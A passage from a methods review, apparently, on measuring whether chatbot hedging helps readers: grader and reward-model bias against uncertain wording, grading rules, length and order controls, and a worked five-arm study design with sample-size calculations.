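The differences Nahar and colleagues report imply that a false answer scored roughly 1.6 points higher for satisfaction than an abstention. A model that maximised satisfaction would therefore answer even when it was sure to be wrong. This is a stronger incentive to guess than the one Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks, where a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Nahar and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could teach models to guess.

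These ratings came from people who didn't have to use the answers and hadn't yet learned which were false. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people's overall impression of the chatbot fell by 1.85 points out of 5 when they learned its answer was wrong. The two studies asked different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a drop of that size might put false answers below abstentions. Researchers could easily check this by asking people how satisfied they are before and after revealing the truth.

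A model that abstains can score well on readers' accuracy if readers can look for answers elsewhere. The group without AI answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of what people do when a model declines every question. This group got more questions right than people who saw unhedged AI answers, and spent less time on each question (1.6 minutes against 2.1).

That result depends on an AI that was wrong half the time, but the same figures can be used to estimate how accurate an AI would have to be before its answers helped. Compared with no answer, an unhedged answer raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 31.7 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of answers that are right, the answers help on balance when

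10.6 × p > 31.7 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above about 0.75. For the group that saw first-person hedges, the gain was 12.3 points and the loss 16.9, so the answers help when p is above about 0.58. A model that is right about 60% of the time, as in the bridge example, would leave these readers slightly better off if it sometimes hedged, but worse off if it never did.

The exact thresholds are unreliable because they come from eight questions and assume that people would treat a better AI the same way. They also depend on readers being able and willing to search. People who get "I don't know" from a chatbot may give up, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had no chatbot and had to submit an answer. An evaluator can test whether people give up by including a group that sees the abstentions and has the same access to other sources as everyone else.

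In experiments with 3,132 people, reported in July 2026, access to wrong AI advice nearly ended people's willingness to say "I don't know". Kim and colleagues couldn't have detected this effect because they required a yes or a no. Letting readers answer "I don't know", and counting that separately from a wrong answer, would show whether a false "1931" leads someone to order the plaque when they would otherwise have gone to the archives.

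## Controlling for bias in the graders

Experiments with readers are slow and expensive, so most evaluations use an LLM judge for at least part of the work. If the judge penalises hedging itself, a constraint that adds hedges can appear harmful when it isn't. Suppose a model gives the right opening year for 80 of 100 bridges, and a hedging rule adds "I think" to every answer without changing any dates. A judge that rejects one in ten of the correct hedged answers will count only 72 as correct, and the rule will seem to have lowered accuracy by eight percentage points. Grading more answers won't fix this, because the judge will still reject about the same share of correct ones.

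### The same answers in three wordings

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the best-known test of whether language models grade answers differently depending on how confident they sound. It uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each one, adding a confident phrase such as "I am certain" to one version and an unsure phrase such as "I'm not sure" to the other. Each judge model was given the question, a reference answer and one version, and graded that version as correct or incorrect.

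The table shows how often the judges' verdicts on GPT-4's answers were correct. All the judges are now old.

| Judge | Right answers: confident | Right: neutral | Right: unsure | Wrong answers: confident | Wrong: neutral | Wrong: unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90.1% | 95.0% | 47.8% | 61.6% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.4% | 94.8% | 91.8% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.4% | 91.1% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
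| GPT-4-turbo | 91.4% | 91.7% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.7% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

(The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that favoured answers with added phrases. But its breakdown by dataset shows that the main table has this judge's figures for right and wrong answers the wrong way round. The table above corrects this.)

When answers were worded unsurely, every judge accepted fewer of the right ones. The judges also caught more wrong answers, but only because they rejected more answers of both kinds. These changes partly offset each other in overall accuracy. If half the answers had been wrong, Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy would have fallen only from 70.9% to 67.5% with unsure wording, even though it then rejected more than half of the right answers. Evaluators should therefore report results for right and wrong answers separately.

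Some of the shift may be reasonable. The unsure phrases came from a list of the ones language models use most, and about 15% of them were "I don't know" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which sound like abstentions. Another 7% were "seems unlikely", which can reverse the meaning of a correct answer.

The same phrases had little effect on human graders' accuracy, however. Nine people, three for each wording, graded 100 of the answers using the reference answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% for confident and neutral wording and 87.0% for unsure wording. A test of this size would probably have detected a bias as large as GPT-4o's, but might have missed one as small as Llama-3-70B's.

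### Counting switched verdicts

EMBER also reports a verdict switch rate, the share of verdicts that change when the wording does. Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers when they contain no hedges. When the same answers contain hedges, it rejects 12 of those 90 and accepts 4 of the 10 it had rejected. Its accuracy falls by 8 points, but its verdict switch rate is 16%.

The switch rate reveals instability that may not show up in accuracy. In a second part of EMBER, judges had to choose the right answer from a pair. When both answers had unsure wording, Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its verdicts, but its accuracy rose by 1.9 points because the changes nearly cancelled out. One weakness of the switch rate is that a judge may also change some verdicts when it sees the same text again.

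When only one answer in the pair was hedged, the graders chose it less often. GPT-4o chose the right answer 93.3% of the time when neither answer was hedged, 88.3% when only the right one was and 96.2% when only the wrong one was. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. Although pairwise scoring can exaggerate the effect of tone, GPT-4o lost only 5 points when the right answer was hedged, compared with 19 when it graded GPT-4's answers one at a time.

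Llama-3-70B shows the opposite pattern. It lost only 3 points when it graded single answers against a reference. The researchers also used it, without reference answers, to compare GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of these comparisons, but 22.8% after the researchers added unsure phrases to GPT-4o's answers. A judge that passes a test on one task can evidently fail on another, so the test has to use the task and prompt planned for the evaluation.

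### Judges that correct themselves

EMBER tested two remedies with Llama-3-70B as the judge, a warning that phrases such as hedges "may be deceiving" and an instruction to reason step by step. When only the right answer in a pair had a hedge, the judge's loss of accuracy fell from 16.5 points to 14.2 with the warning and 7.7 with reasoning. But both remedies made the bias worse when the judge graded single answers from GPT-4, where the loss on right answers rose from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning.

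*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu et al.) tested newer judges and stronger remedies in October 2026. Its confidence-bias test used 500 questions about common misconceptions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote the wrong answer assertively ("It is definitively established that") and the right one tentatively ("It is possible that"). The judge then had to choose the right answer.

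They compared an ordinary prompt with three remedies. The first was a prompt that warned the judge about the bias. In the second, a small model trained to detect bias critiqued the judge's first verdict, and the judge then decided again. In the third, which they call self-debiasing, the judge wrote this critique itself.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Outside critic | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
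| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 91.6% | 96.2% |

The warning and self-debiasing each roughly halved the errors of the two weaker judges, while the outside critic slightly increased them. The critic's training had covered four other biases but not this one. Claude had almost no room to improve.

This is encouraging, but the right answer was always the tentative one, so a judge that always preferred hedges would have scored 100%. The warning may have made the judges fairer or pushed them towards tentative answers. Repeating the test with the right answer worded assertively would show which. The test also had no neutral versions of the same pairs, so some of the original errors may have had nothing to do with tone. Finally, a judge that knows the facts can ignore the wording, but this may be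 harder when it has to decide which of two explanations is more useful.

### Reward models and human preferences

A reward model scores answers to approximate human preference, and developers use these scores to train chat models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. They wanted the scores to follow OpenAI's ranking, from a confident right answer at the top to a confident wrong one at the bottom.

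All five models scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy in ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. An evaluator who used one of these models' scores to measure quality would find that hedging lowers it.

Fein and colleagues largely corrected this bias by finding the direction in each reward model's activations that separates hedged from unhedged answers, and removing it. The corrected models preferred the unhedged version on questions they had ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. This method needs access to the model's internals, so it won't work for a commercial judge.

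Reward models learn from people's choices, which seem to reflect some dislike of hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found a bias against uncertain wording in human preference data but no matching preference for emphatic wording, as annotators chose plain text slightly more often than text with words of certainty. This doesn't contradict the human result in EMBER, because EMBER's graders had the correct answer and only had to say whether an answer matched it. Preference annotators usually choose the answer they like better, which can mean choosing a false answer over an abstention.

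Two analyses from April 2026 bear on hedging less directly. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were slightly longer on average, and that whether an answer was a refusal made little difference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026), removing the least consistent annotators from ratings of harmfulness flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Human ratings are therefore not automatically a reliable standard for checking a judge. It helps to give raters the correct answer, ask about one quality at a time, and repeat some items to check whether their answers are consistent.

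### Length, order and model family

Hedges add words, so a judge's reaction to length can look like a reaction to hedging. In 2023, researchers usually worried that judges favoured long answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer even when people preferred the shorter one.

Newer judges may penalise padding instead of rewarding it. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two LLM judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All five newer judges marked down a better answer when it contained padding, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding. Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in several recent reward models, which developers had trained not to favour long answers.

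The symptom is that the gap in scores between hedged and unhedged answers grows with the gap in length. AlpacaEval, a public ranking of chat models, deals with this by estimating which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. In its simplest form, the calculation is

log-odds of preferring the hedged answer = a + b × (difference in length),

where a is the preference at equal length. Style-controlled rankings add features such as headings, lists and bold text. These differences are common. In data from public chatbot comparisons, *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that one answer had more structured formatting in 71% of pairs, while one acknowledged its limits or uncertainty more in only 27%.

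Adjusting for length can also hide real harm. If a hedging instruction makes the model leave out half its facts, the answer is shorter because it contains less, and adjusting for length removes part of that loss from the measured effect. The evaluator should report the results with and without the adjustment, along with the number of claims that remain in the answer.

If the hedged answer always comes second, a judge that favours the first answer will seem to dislike hedges. When the order is random, this bias shows up as one position winning clearly more than half the time. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts corrects for it. Newer judges are less affected by order. Beyond the verdicts that changed on a plain repeat, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 for the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, compared with 37 and 21 for the two judges from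 2024. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges in its tests, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

Judges also tend to favour text from their own model family. This bias mostly cancels out when the same model writes both the hedged and the unhedged answers. If a second model adds the hedges, a judge related to either model may favour one version for its style. A sign of this is that judges from different families disagree about which version is better. The evaluator should use a judge unrelated to both models, or at least check the main judge's results against those of an unrelated judge. Moon, whose main grader came from the same family as some of the models under test, regraded about 3,000 replies with a model from another company. The two graders agreed on whether a reply was an abstention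 in 97.5% of cases.

Adding more judges is not a general solution, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If all of them dislike hedges, a majority vote will preserve that bias. Suppose each of five judges is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 94% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives only 82%.

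### How to count a hedged answer

Graders also need a rule for hedged answers, and the same answer can get different grades under different rules. The most widely used rule for short factual questions comes from SimpleQA, a test that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Its standard grading prompt tells the grading model to classify each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas and colleagues revised this prompt for SimpleQA Verified. The table applies both versions to answers about a bridge that opened in 1931.

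| Answer | Original template | Revised template |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain" | Correct | Correct |
| "Probably 1930, but I'm not certain" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "1930, 1931 or 1932, I'm not sure which" | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "The early 1930s" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

The template grades a hedged answer the same as a flat one, giving credit if it is right and counting a full error if it is wrong. Declining to answer earns no credit but avoids an error. The template doesn't penalise hedging, but it can't measure any benefit from it either, so a model that learned to hedge all its wrong answers and none of its right ones would get the same score as before.

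The label on a published statistic can also mislead readers. Haas and colleagues report the share of replies graded as not attempted in a column headed "Hedged", but this share excludes replies like "Probably 1931, but I'm not certain".

Other templates define the categories differently. Yeh and colleagues told their grader to ignore linguistic cues and accept any answer that "matches, implies or covers" the correct one, so "the early 1930s" might count as correct. The grading scheme in *Cortex* (2026) puts uncertain answers in the same category as refusals, so even "Probably 1931" might get no credit. Signs of a vague rubric are that a reply's grade changes when the same judge grades it again, or that two careful graders disagree about whether the reply is an attempt.

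Haas and colleagues found the weak points of the original template by having the grader mark each reply ten times with a lot of randomness, then reading the replies whose grades varied most. Soft refusals and hedges were a recurring cause. The remedy is to add examples of the disputed cases to the grader's instructions. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of the test, reports that its grader marked too many wrong answers as not attempted. After the researchers added three counter-examples, the grader's agreement with experts on these cases rose from 75.27% to 97.58%.

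A rubric for usefulness must also treat right and wrong answers differently. The one in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) scores answers on whether their confidence matches their correctness, and favours those that specify exactly where they may be wrong. A rubric that is only lenient on hedged errors would encourage models to hedge everything. To prevent this, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows a few hedges, depending on the description's length, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each additional one.

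### Auditing a judge before use

The evaluator can measure a judge's reaction to hedges directly, using hedged and unhedged versions of a fixed set of answers. These should be the kind of answers the study will use, some right and some wrong. It is best to add hedges to some answers and remove them from others, since a judge might react to signs of editing. The two versions should otherwise be identical, and the set should not include phrases like "seems unlikely".

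People should then check that the two versions are otherwise equal. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), three graduate students compared original and altered answers on qualities such as factual consistency and completeness, using 250 pairs for each of several kinds of bias. The paper used an equivalence test to check whether any difference was small enough to ignore.

The judge grades the unhedged answers twice and the hedged ones once, in separate requests, with the prompt planned for the study. The second grading of the unhedged answers measures how often verdicts change when the text stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change on a repeat from the share that change with the altered text, and call the result the excess. If hedging changes 4% of verdicts and repetition changes 3%, the excess is 1 percentage point.

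The evaluator also needs to check whether hedging raises or lowers the score, separately for right and wrong answers. If the judge is grading correctness, hedging should not affect either score. If it is grading usefulness, hedging a right answer can reasonably lower the score slightly, but hedging a wrong answer should raise it. A judge that lowers both scores is biased against hedging.

Researchers have to fix the limit on acceptable bias before the audit, and it should be well below the effect the study is meant to detect. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 points. That standard is sensible for concluding that a judge is biased, but it is a poor basis for approving one. One of their judges had the fewest proven biases largely because it was so erratic that seven of its twelve tests were inconclusive. A judge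 should be approved only if the whole interval lies within the limit.

Suppose a study is looking for a 10-point loss of accuracy, and the evaluator will accept a judge that overstates or understates the loss by at most 3 points. In an audit with 200 right answers, hedging makes the judge reject 5 that it had accepted and accept 3 that it had rejected. The net shift is −1 point, but the judge hasn't passed because the 95% interval runs from about −3.8 to +1.8, which extends beyond the 3-point limit. With 1,000 right answers and the same rates, the interval would run from about −2.2 to +0.2, and the judge would pass for right answers.

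A judge that fails the audit may pass when given a reference answer, a clearer rubric or a warning, or when it uses self-debiasing. The evaluator then has to repeat the whole audit, including pairs in which the right answer is confident and the wrong one hedged, because the remedy may have made the judge favour hedges. The repeat audit should use new answers, since trying several remedies on the same set makes it likely that one will pass by chance. A new version of the judge also needs a new audit, even if its name stays the same.

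## Designing a complete study

Suppose a local history society wants a chatbot to tell its volunteers when bridges opened. Volunteers print the dates they accept in a visitor leaflet and leave out the ones they doubt. The society wants to know whether the chatbot should hedge. The numbers in this study are invented unless they are attributed to a named source.

The society needs five groups of volunteers to explain any effect of telling the chatbot to hedge. With only two groups, one given ordinary answers and the other given answers from a chatbot told to hedge, it could detect a difference in behaviour but not explain it. Any extra instruction might have had the same effect, the hedges might have made people warier of every date, or they might have steered people away from the dates that were wrong.

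### Five versions of the same answers

The evaluator collects 100 answers from the model without any epistemic constraint and saves them. Sixty are right. Each group of readers, or arm, sees the same 100 dates, and only the opening words differ:

- **No constraint:** "It opened in 1931."
- **Placebo:** every answer begins "To answer your question". This rule restricts the wording but leaves the confidence alone.
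- **Uniform hedging:** every answer begins "I'm not certain, but".
- **Matched hedging:** the 40 answers the model is least sure of begin with the hedge, and the other 60 with the placebo phrase.
- **Shuffled hedging:** a program distributes the same 40 hedges and 60 placebo phrases among the answers at random.

Both phrases are four words long, so length can't explain any difference between the last four arms. Each useful comparison is the difference between two arms.

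| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Placebo minus no constraint | The effect of adding any stock phrase |
| Uniform hedging minus placebo | The effect of hedging itself |
| Matched minus shuffled | The value of placing hedges well |
| Matched minus placebo | The whole effect of well-placed hedges |

A placebo is worth including because placebos have overturned several apparent results. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), showing a small French language model some French–English vocabulary before English test questions seemed to raise its scores by 5 to 9 percentage points. In a controlled rerun, relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points and random, unrelated vocabulary added 2.60. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) describes a test closer to an epistemic constraint, in which a prompt told a small code-writing model to apply the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about testing claims severely.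 Structured prompts raised the share of problems the model solved within eight attempts by about 20 points, but the full Popper prompt did no better than one that kept only its headings.

The choice of placebo also affects the measured effect of hedging. The business instructions that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested could serve as placebos. Compared with their instruction to keep a professional tone, hedging gives comprehensiveness ratings that are 13.8 percentage points lower for Llama and 6.6 lower for Qwen. Compared with their ban on greetings, it gives ratings that are 8.8 points lower for Llama but 13.6 points higher for Qwen. An evaluator who chose the placebo after seeing the results could therefore make hedging appear either to raise or to lower Qwen's ratings. The evaluator should choose the placebo in advance, pick one that changes about as much of each answer as the hedge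 does, and check that it leaves the answers sounding as sure as they did without it.

The shuffled arm controls for the number and wording of the hedges. A single random shuffle could easily put as few as 11 or as many as 21 of the 40 hedges on wrong answers, so the evaluator should make a new shuffle for each reader.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) used the same idea to test whether small code-writing models learn from their errors. A model trained on real error information solved 8 of 40 hard cases, no better than without this training. A model trained with the error information attached to the wrong tasks solved 10. As İşcan points out, these numbers are too small to show that the two kinds of training are equally good. But without the mismatched version, any gain might have looked like learning from errors.

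*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration*, the puzzle experiment described earlier, came close to this design. It held the moves fixed and kept the average lengths of the described messages within about two words of each other. It then compared 36 perfectly placed hedges with 42 placed according to the model's own uncertainty, and found that perfect placement beats the model's placement. Because it had no shuffled arm, it doesn't show whether the model's placement beats chance.

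### What readers accept

Suppose readers accept 80% of plain answers and 40% of hedged ones, whether or not the answer is right. Matched hedging puts 30 of its 40 hedges on wrong answers and 10 on right ones. As a confidence signal, these hedges have an AUROC of about 0.79, which is realistic for current methods. Shuffled hedging puts an average of 16 hedges on wrong answers and 24 on right ones.

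In the matched arm, readers accept 80% of the 50 plain right answers and 40% of the 10 hedged ones, for a total of 44 right answers (40 + 4). They also accept 80% of the 10 plain wrong answers and 40% of the 30 hedged ones, for a total of 20 wrong answers (8 + 12). Readers score 1 point for accepting a right answer, −1 for accepting a wrong one and 0 for leaving a date out.

| Arm | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted | Score |
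|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 48 | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| Placebo | 48 | 32 | 80 | 16 |
| Uniform hedging | 24 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| Matched hedging | 44 | 20 | 64 | 24 |
| Shuffled hedging | 38.4 | 25.6 | 64 | 12.8 |

Readers accept 64 answers in both the matched and the shuffled arms, so overall agreement would show no difference, although one arm's score is nearly twice the other's. Overall agreement can also rise without any benefit, as it did when Villavicencio and colleagues shaded uncertain words.

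Shuffled hedges reduce readers' acceptance of both right and wrong answers by a fifth. Readers accept 9.6 fewer right dates and 6.4 fewer wrong ones than they would without hedges, which is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong date does more than 1.5 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. An experiment can therefore favour hedging even when the hedges are badly placed, if errors are harmful enough. Matched hedging is better than shuffled hedging however harmful errors are, because readers accept 5.6 more right dates and 5.6 fewer wrong ones.

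A hedge on one answer may affect how readers treat the others, which the table doesn't account for. In the puzzle experiment, perfectly placed hedges seemed to make people warier of wrong moves that had no hedge, which they accepted 37% of the time instead of 51%. With the model's own hedges, people accepted the errors it missed slightly more often than without hedges (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. In the uniform arm, readers may stop noticing a phrase that opens every answer. So each reader should see only one arm, and the evaluator should measure the acceptance rates in every arm instead of assuming them.

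### Keeping other differences out

Saving the answers first gives every arm the same number of correct dates. In an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), every group's search tool gave the same responses, and only the coloured highlighting of the measurements varied. The researchers also mixed routine tasks, which the tool would probably get right, with a challenging one it would probably get wrong.

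A test of hedging needs a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the proportions affect the result. Suppose 90 of the 100 answers were right, and the model hedged the same percentage of the right answers and the same percentage of the wrong ones as before. With matched hedging, readers would accept 66 right answers and 5 wrong ones, for a score of 61. With no hedges, they would accept 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for a score of 64. Matched hedging would now do slightly worse, unless a wrong date did more than twice as much harm as a right one did good. An evaluator can include extra difficult questions to get enough errors to study, but should then reweight the results to match the questions people ask.

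Topics can differ in difficulty and in how much readers trust any answer about them. If most of the matched hedges are on answers about medieval bridges, readers might do better just because the hedges make them distrust medieval dates. Shuffling hedges only within each topic removes that benefit from the comparison, while shuffling across all topics leaves it in. Either method can be sensible, but a developer who could put a warning on every answer about medieval bridges should shuffle within topics, to find out whether hedging individual answers adds anything.

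Stakes affect both the score and how readers behave. Someone choosing a date for a leaflet may accept an answer that they would check before ordering a plaque. The evaluator can pay readers according to the score and run a second version that deducts three points for a wrong date. Readers who understand the hedges should then accept fewer hedged answers. If they accept just as many, they may not be taking the stakes seriously, which would limit what the experiment can show about high-stakes errors.

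Readers who already know when a bridge opened can ignore the chatbot. Random assignment spreads them evenly among the arms, but they still dilute the effect. If a quarter of the decisions came from such readers, the 11.2-point gap between matched and shuffled hedging would shrink to 8.4. The evaluator should therefore ask readers which bridges they already knew about.

Experience with the chatbot could change the results much more. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged, over 50 trials, whether an AI had correctly named the most common colour of dot. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue, and people learned after each trial whether they had judged correctly. In the group with ordinary confidence scores, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 48% in the first ten trials to 18% in the last ten. People also learned to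 correct for an overconfident AI, but when high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% never really adapted.

In the bridge study, a reader with enough feedback would learn that 83% of the plain answers in the matched arm are right, but only 25% of the hedged ones. This reader would accept all the plain answers and no hedged ones, scoring 50 − 10 = 40. In the shuffled arm, both kinds of answer are right 60% of the time, so the reader would do best by accepting everything, which scores 20. The benefit of placing hedges well would therefore grow from 11.2 points to 20.

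Real readers would probably learn more slowly. Li and Steyvers' confidence scores were so informative that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly, compared with 80% for the matched hedges. Chatbot users also rarely find out straight away whether an answer was right. The main experiment should therefore give no feedback. Readers can then judge a further 30 answers with feedback, to show how much they learn. Order should be random, and the evaluator should analyse the two stages separately.

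### When to adjust for length

Testing readers on fixed answers can show how they respond to hedges, but not whether an instruction to hedge makes the model write worse answers. Suppose the society also wants a short history of each bridge. The model writes two histories of each bridge, one with a hedging instruction and one with a placebo instruction, and people choose the more useful one without knowing which instruction produced it.

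Judges may favour long answers for bad reasons, which is an argument for adjusting for length if the hedged history is shorter. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) describes AI agents trying to persuade one another. An agent's reasoning persuaded the other agent 65.8% of the time, compared with 62.3% for meaningless padding of the same length and 70.9% for repeating the conclusion to fill the space.

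*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the length adjustment described earlier, which works well against padding. The win rate of one version of GPT-4 varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, but the adjusted rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also brought the order of models closer to a ranking based on people's votes.

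The adjustment treats length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the judge's preference through length when it shouldn't. This makes sense for padding, but if a constraint shortens answers by removing facts, that loss is part of the constraint's effect.

Suppose the placebo history gives 12 facts in 300 words and the hedged one gives 6 facts in 150, and people prefer the hedged version only 20% of the time. The adjustment could attribute the whole preference to length and estimate that people would prefer the hedged version 50% of the time if the two were equally long. That might be a fair estimate for a 300-word hedged history, but the model wrote a 150-word one that gave readers half as many facts.

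Dubois and colleagues showed the danger of adjusting win rates for length by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. They left intact only some answers that were much better than the rival answers and about as long. The altered set's win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after. They then added a safeguard that lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

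Dividing the number of facts by the number of words has the same fault. The answers that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues collected under word and punctuation bans lost about half their claims and half their length, so the number of claims per word hardly changed. Qwen's answers kept only 38.2% of the claims, but in 26.9% of the length, so they would score about 40% higher per word than the originals.

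*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into desirability (such as trustworthiness), which doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. Counting claims helps show which of these has changed. If both histories contain the same facts and one is longer because of its hedges, the length-adjusted result is fairer. If the shorter history contains fewer facts, the unadjusted result should be the main one. The evaluator won't know in advance which will happen, so the safest plan is to make the unadjusted result primary.

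The adjustment can also fail for a statistical reason. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it works only if each model has written both long and short answers. If every hedged history is shorter than every placebo history, there are no pairs of equal length from which to estimate the adjustment. Using only pairs of similar length doesn't help much, because few may remain. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which compares medical language models, this left only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions for four of the models.

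A better solution is to have the model write a third history, unhedged and limited to 150 words. Comparing the hedged history with this one estimates the effect of hedging at that length, and comparing the hedged history with the full placebo version gives the effect that users would experience.

### How many judgements the study needs

If hedging makes no difference, people should choose the hedged history half the time. Suppose the society wants to be able to detect a true win rate of 55%, which is equivalent to detecting 45%. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size with a 5% significance test. The number of independent comparisons needed is

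n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally popular options, and the 0.05 is the difference between 55% and 50%. The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the difference gets smaller. About 200 would be enough to detect a win rate of 60%.

These comparisons are independent only if each one concerns a different question. If five people judge the same pair of histories, their choices will tend to agree, because they are all reacting to the same texts. *GYROval* (2026) applies a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish to this problem. The design effect is

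1 + ρ × (m − 1),

where m is the number of judgements per question and ρ is the correlation between judgements of the same question. With five judgements and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8. The study therefore needs about 780 × 1.8 ≈ 1,400 judgements, on 280 questions.

If the evaluator collected only 780 judgements, on 156 questions, the power would drop from 80% to about 55%. Treating those 780 judgements as independent would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the scores for each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages. When questions also come in groups, such as several about one passage, the scores should be averaged by group in the same way. Doing so tripled the standard error on one reading test.

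Extra judgements can't fully make up for a shortage of questions. If judgements on the same question have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of them provides no more information than five independent judgements. A study with 100 questions is therefore limited to the equivalent of 500 independent judgements and could never reach 780, however many people took part.

The reader experiment needs its own sample-size calculation. The expected gain from matched hedging over the placebo is 8 points per 100 answers, or 0.08 per answer. The variance of the score per answer is about 0.58 with matched hedging and 0.77 with the placebo, so each arm needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 + 0.77) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 1,650 independent decisions. If each reader judges 20 answers and decisions by the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so each arm needs about 4,800 decisions, or 240 readers.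 The whole experiment needs 1,200 readers.

All the arms use the same answers, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out when the evaluator compares the arms question by question. Miller calculates that this kind of pairing cuts the variance of a comparison by a third if the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. A result from 100 bridges and one model may still not apply to other subjects or models. Adding a few models doesn't solve this, because they are a small sample. *GYROval* gives about 50 models as the usual minimum for this kind of analysis and reports that with 11 to 20 models, a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8–12% of the time.

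### From plan to verdict

Before collecting any reader data, the society publishes a plan with the exact wording of the five arms, the 100 saved answers, the score, the number of readers, and the rules for excluding anyone. The plan also reports the results of the checks on the hedges and on any LLM judge.

The plan's decision rule is modelled on İşcan's, which requires a method to beat both the untreated baseline and its placebo. The society will adopt matched hedging only if it scores significantly higher than both the placebo and the shuffled arm, by at least 5 points in each case. If it beats only the placebo, readers may have become more cautious in general. If it beats only the shuffled arm, well-placed hedges are better than badly placed ones, but perhaps no better than none.

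The society also plans to test whether uniform hedging differs from the placebo. Because this makes two tests, it uses Holm's correction, under which the smaller p-value must be below 0.025 and, if it is, the other must be below 0.05. Five arms allow ten pairwise comparisons, so anyone who looks at all ten has to correct for all ten. *evalci* (2026) describes software that does this automatically, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report.

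Suppose the scores are 16.5 for no constraint, 15.8 for the placebo, 9.5 for uniform hedging, 23.6 for matched hedging and 13.4 for shuffled hedging. Matched hedging then scores 7.8 points higher than the placebo (95% interval 2.2 to 13.4) and 10.2 points higher than shuffled hedging (4.9 to 15.5). Uniform hedging scores 6.3 points lower than the placebo (0.9 to 11.7). The results for both questions are significant under Holm's test, with p-values of about 0.007 and 0.02.

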